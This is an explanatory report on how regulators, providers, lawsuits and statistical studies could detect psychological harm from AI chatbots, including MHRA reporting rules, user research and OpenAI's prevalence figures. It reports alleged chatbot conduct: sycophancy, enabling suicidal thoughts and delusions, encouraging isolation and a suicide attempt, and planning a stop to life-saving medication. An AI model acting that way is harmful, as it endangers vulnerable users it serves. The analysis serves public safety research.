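The British definition of a serious deterioration in health includes life-threatening illness or injury, a stay in hospital, chronic disease, and treatment needed to prevent life-threatening illness or permanent impairment. Among psychological harms, a suicide attempt would normally qualify, as would a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital. The EU MDR refers to a "temporary or permanent" serious deterioration, so a harm need not be permanent to be reportable there.

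It is much less clear whether the definition covers dependence on a chatbot, withdrawal from friends or several weeks of lower mood. A manufacturer might have to record these as side effects and watch for a trend, but it could reasonably conclude that a single case was not serious. If a user stops seeing her family after months of encouragement from a chatbot, the case might therefore be recorded only in the manufacturer's own files.

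The MHRA's examples of reportable incidents have begun to cover chatbots. None of its 29 general examples describes psychological harm, though one concerns equipment that monitors vital signs in mental-health hospitals. Burges Salmon's *MHRA publishes new adverse incidents guidance for software as a medical device* says that separate guidance for software treats indirect harm as the most likely kind, and that its examples include mental-health tools that fail to alert professionals. In 2025 the MHRA added therapy chatbots to the software guidance. Its report on the change mentions chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions, and faults in virtual-reality therapy that cause disorientation or anxiety.

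*Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* surveyed 20 experts over three rounds of questionnaires. The experts agreed on 41 of 64 proposals. They recommended, among other things, redefining serious adverse events for digital mental-health treatments and reconsidering whether a short-term worsening of symptoms is a risk of therapy. Such worsening is hard to classify because facing a fear often makes people more anxious at first. If every such reaction counted as an incident, reports of ordinary treatment could make reports of harm hard to find.

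### Products with no duty to report

These duties apply only to devices. If the developer of a general-purpose assistant learned that a British user had died after discussing suicide with it, device law would not require the developer to tell the MHRA, investigate or change anything, so the fines that the National Commission proposed would not apply. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report some serious incidents, but it does not cover Great Britain.

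*Non-technical summary* (2025), which accompanied an official call for evidence on AI in healthcare, accepts that a future framework should also consider AI tools that are not medical devices, but proposes no reporting duty for them.

### Why few people would report a harm

Manufacturers and regulators both depend partly on users to tell them what went wrong. In November 2025 the MHRA published a study of how likely users are to do this, based on research with 200 people by the firm Woodnewton. Woodnewton held 24 focus groups with 131 adults, most of whom had a diagnosed mental-health condition, and six with 39 young people aged 13 to 17. It also interviewed 30 professionals, including GPs, therapists, social workers and school staff.

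Participants in the study described what they regarded as harm, without being given a clinical definition. They mentioned misleading diagnoses, worse isolation, lower self-worth, addictive use, bad advice from other users and being diverted from effective help. Some worried that an AI would learn a user's negative beliefs and repeat them back. But most thought mental-health apps carried little risk, and were far more concerned about social media.

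Participants doubted that they would recognise harm in themselves. Mental health changes for many reasons, and someone who feels worse after a month with an app may also have changed medication or lost a job. Many would blame themselves or decide that the app did not suit them, and the usual response would be to delete it. Others expected a report to make no difference, or thought reporting would be too hard while unwell.

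Woodnewton also lists not knowing how to report as a reason people don't report problems, but participants were generally confident they could find out how if they were motivated. Publicising how to report would probably help people who already suspect an app of causing problems, but would do less for those who never connect the app with how they feel.

The sample was too small and too carefully selected to show how common these attitudes are. Participants were also mostly imagining what they would do, and someone whose child had been hurt might act very differently.

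### The Yellow Card route

The public can report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices through the MHRA's official Yellow Card scheme. The scheme was originally meant for health professionals, but patients, carers and relatives can now report directly. If the MHRA tells a manufacturer about a report, the manufacturer must consider whether the incident is serious. If it decides otherwise, it must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule it. One person's report can therefore start an investigation, provided the product is a medical device. No manufacturer would have to respond to a report about a general-purpose assistant.

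Few people know the scheme exists. In separate research from 2024, only 14% of the public felt they knew even a little about it. No participant in the Woodnewton study, including the professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report a mental-health app. Most were impressed once they saw the website, though they noticed that nothing on the front page suggested the scheme covered such apps. The MHRA has since edited the site to make this clearer.

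Filing a Yellow Card report is a lot to expect of someone in a crisis, because it brings the reporter no treatment or compensation. Woodnewton compares it to giving blood, since the benefit goes to other people.

Participants said they would probably tell a clinician about a problem with an app if that clinician had recommended it and was still treating them. Without a clinician, they would delete the app and perhaps leave a bad review. The young people might tell a teacher, but were extremely unlikely to report the problem on a separate website. The most plausible reporter is therefore a relative or friend, but they would first have to know about the conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Under a similar scheme, none of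 them could have reported those conversations while she was alive.

Participants wanted apps to ask users regularly how things were going and to pass serious complaints on to the Yellow Card scheme, which would be much easier for users than finding a government website. This would still miss people who had already deleted the app, and deleting it was the most common response to harm.

### What providers can see in their own logs

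Providers hold the conversations, so they do not need to wait for reports. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of each of three kinds of trouble, and Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
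| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't simply be added. They also measure users' distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and many of these people would have been just as unwell without it.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what each kind of trouble looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system to flag conversations that matched. It warns that such signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the results considerably. Suppose 10,000 of ten million users are planning suicide. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so the estimate would be nearly double the true number.

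OpenAI expects its measurement methods to change, so later figures may not be comparable. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, outsiders could not tell whether users were safer or the method had changed. A device manufacturer in Great Britain must set out in its surveillance plan the statistical method it will use to detect trends. A similar rule for general-purpose assistants would make providers' figures much more useful, even if each provider chose its own method.

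A company can detect a dangerous conversation and still not act on it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. In October 2026, the month OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that safeguards meant to warn parents had not done so.

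The logs also cover only the conversation itself. If a user who has talked about suicide never returns, the provider may not know whether that person died, recovered or moved to another chatbot.

### What the lawsuits have disclosed

Most of what the public knows about individual deaths comes from American lawsuits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They allege that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, the failure came after OpenAI's software had detected the danger.

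Families have continued to file cases. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Counting suicides would miss some of the alleged deaths. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Counting all deaths would still miss the man in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

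Google, like OpenAI, has been sued. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession". The case has since moved to a federal court in California.

These are allegations, the cases filed in the autumn of 2026 are at an early stage, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. Complaints can show how a conversation developed over months, which a survey or a percentage cannot. But they are a poor form of surveillance, because they depend on a family finding the messages, suspecting the chatbot and being able to sue. A device manufacturer that learned of a death in Great Britain possibly related to its device would have ten days to report it, whether or not the family sued.

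### Finding extra deaths among ten million users

Individual cases cannot establish whether a chatbot raises the number of suicides. The official suicide rate in England and Wales is about 11 per 100,000 people a year. If ten million people with that average risk use a chatbot, about 1,100 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect. Some will have talked to it shortly before they died, and their families may understandably blame it.

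Suppose the chatbot raises the rate by 5%, or 55 extra deaths a year. The yearly total typically varies by chance by about the square root of the expected number, or 33, so an excess of 55 is only 1.7 times the chance variation. By the usual statistical standard, an analyst rules out chance only when this ratio reaches about 2, and a study needs an expected ratio of about 2.8 to have an 80% probability of detecting the effect.

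More data, a commoner outcome or a narrower group would all help:

| What researchers count | Expected without the effect | Chance variation | Extra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides among 10 million users in one year | 1,100 | 33 | 55 | 1.7 |
| The same over three years | 3,300 | 57 | 165 | 2.9 |
| An outcome ten times as common, in one year | 11,000 | 105 | 550 | 5.2 |
| Suicides among 50,000 high-risk users in one year | 250 | 16 | 55 | 3.5 |

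The more common outcome might be a hospital admission for self-harm. The last row assumes that one in 200 high-risk users would have died anyway and that all the extra deaths occur in the high-risk group.

Three years is a long time for a product that changes every few weeks. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted about four days. Among ten million users, about 12 suicides would be expected in four days even if the chatbot had no effect. A 50% rise would add six deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance variation of three or four.

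The table also assumes that researchers know the users' normal suicide rate, which they don't. Chatbot users are younger than the population as a whole, but people in distress may use chatbots more. If their normal rate were 12 per 100,000 instead of 11, there would be 100 more deaths than expected, nearly twice the effect in the example. Counting for longer would not remove this error. A chatbot could also cause 55 suicides without changing the total number of deaths if it prevented 55 others.

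### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

Researchers would not need to know the normal rate if they could compare randomly assigned groups. A provider could give half its users a new version and leave the rest on the old one for several months, as long as both versions had passed their safety tests and nobody had good reason to think either was worse. Detecting a 5% difference in suicides would require nearly 60 million users in each group for a year. For an outcome ten times as common, about six million in each would be enough. The trial would not show whether either version was better than having no chatbot.

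In a smaller study, researchers could work with coroners to compare the conversations of people who died by suicide with those of users who had shown similar signs of distress and survived. If the chatbot had discouraged those who died much more often from confiding in their families, that would be evidence that such replies are dangerous. It would not prove it, because people closer to suicide may write different messages and so receive different replies.

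Both designs require researchers to link a provider's conversations to hospital or death records, because neither source contains both the exposure and the outcome. EU and UK data-protection law gives health information special protection but does not forbid this linkage. Users can give explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the provider would have to ask before a crisis. The law also permits scientific research without consent under certain conditions, including safeguards such as replacing names with codes. In England and Wales, researchers who want confidential NHS records without consent usually need separate approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. Data-protection law does not cover people who have died, but a duty of confidentiality may continue, and their conversations often contain details about living relatives, whom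 the law does cover.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in both its EU and UK versions, also allows health data to be used for public health reasons where other legislation provides for it, and gives the safety of medical devices as an example. The maker of a certified therapy app can cite its surveillance duties under device law, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant has no such duties, so it would probably need users' consent or a research project with its own approvals.
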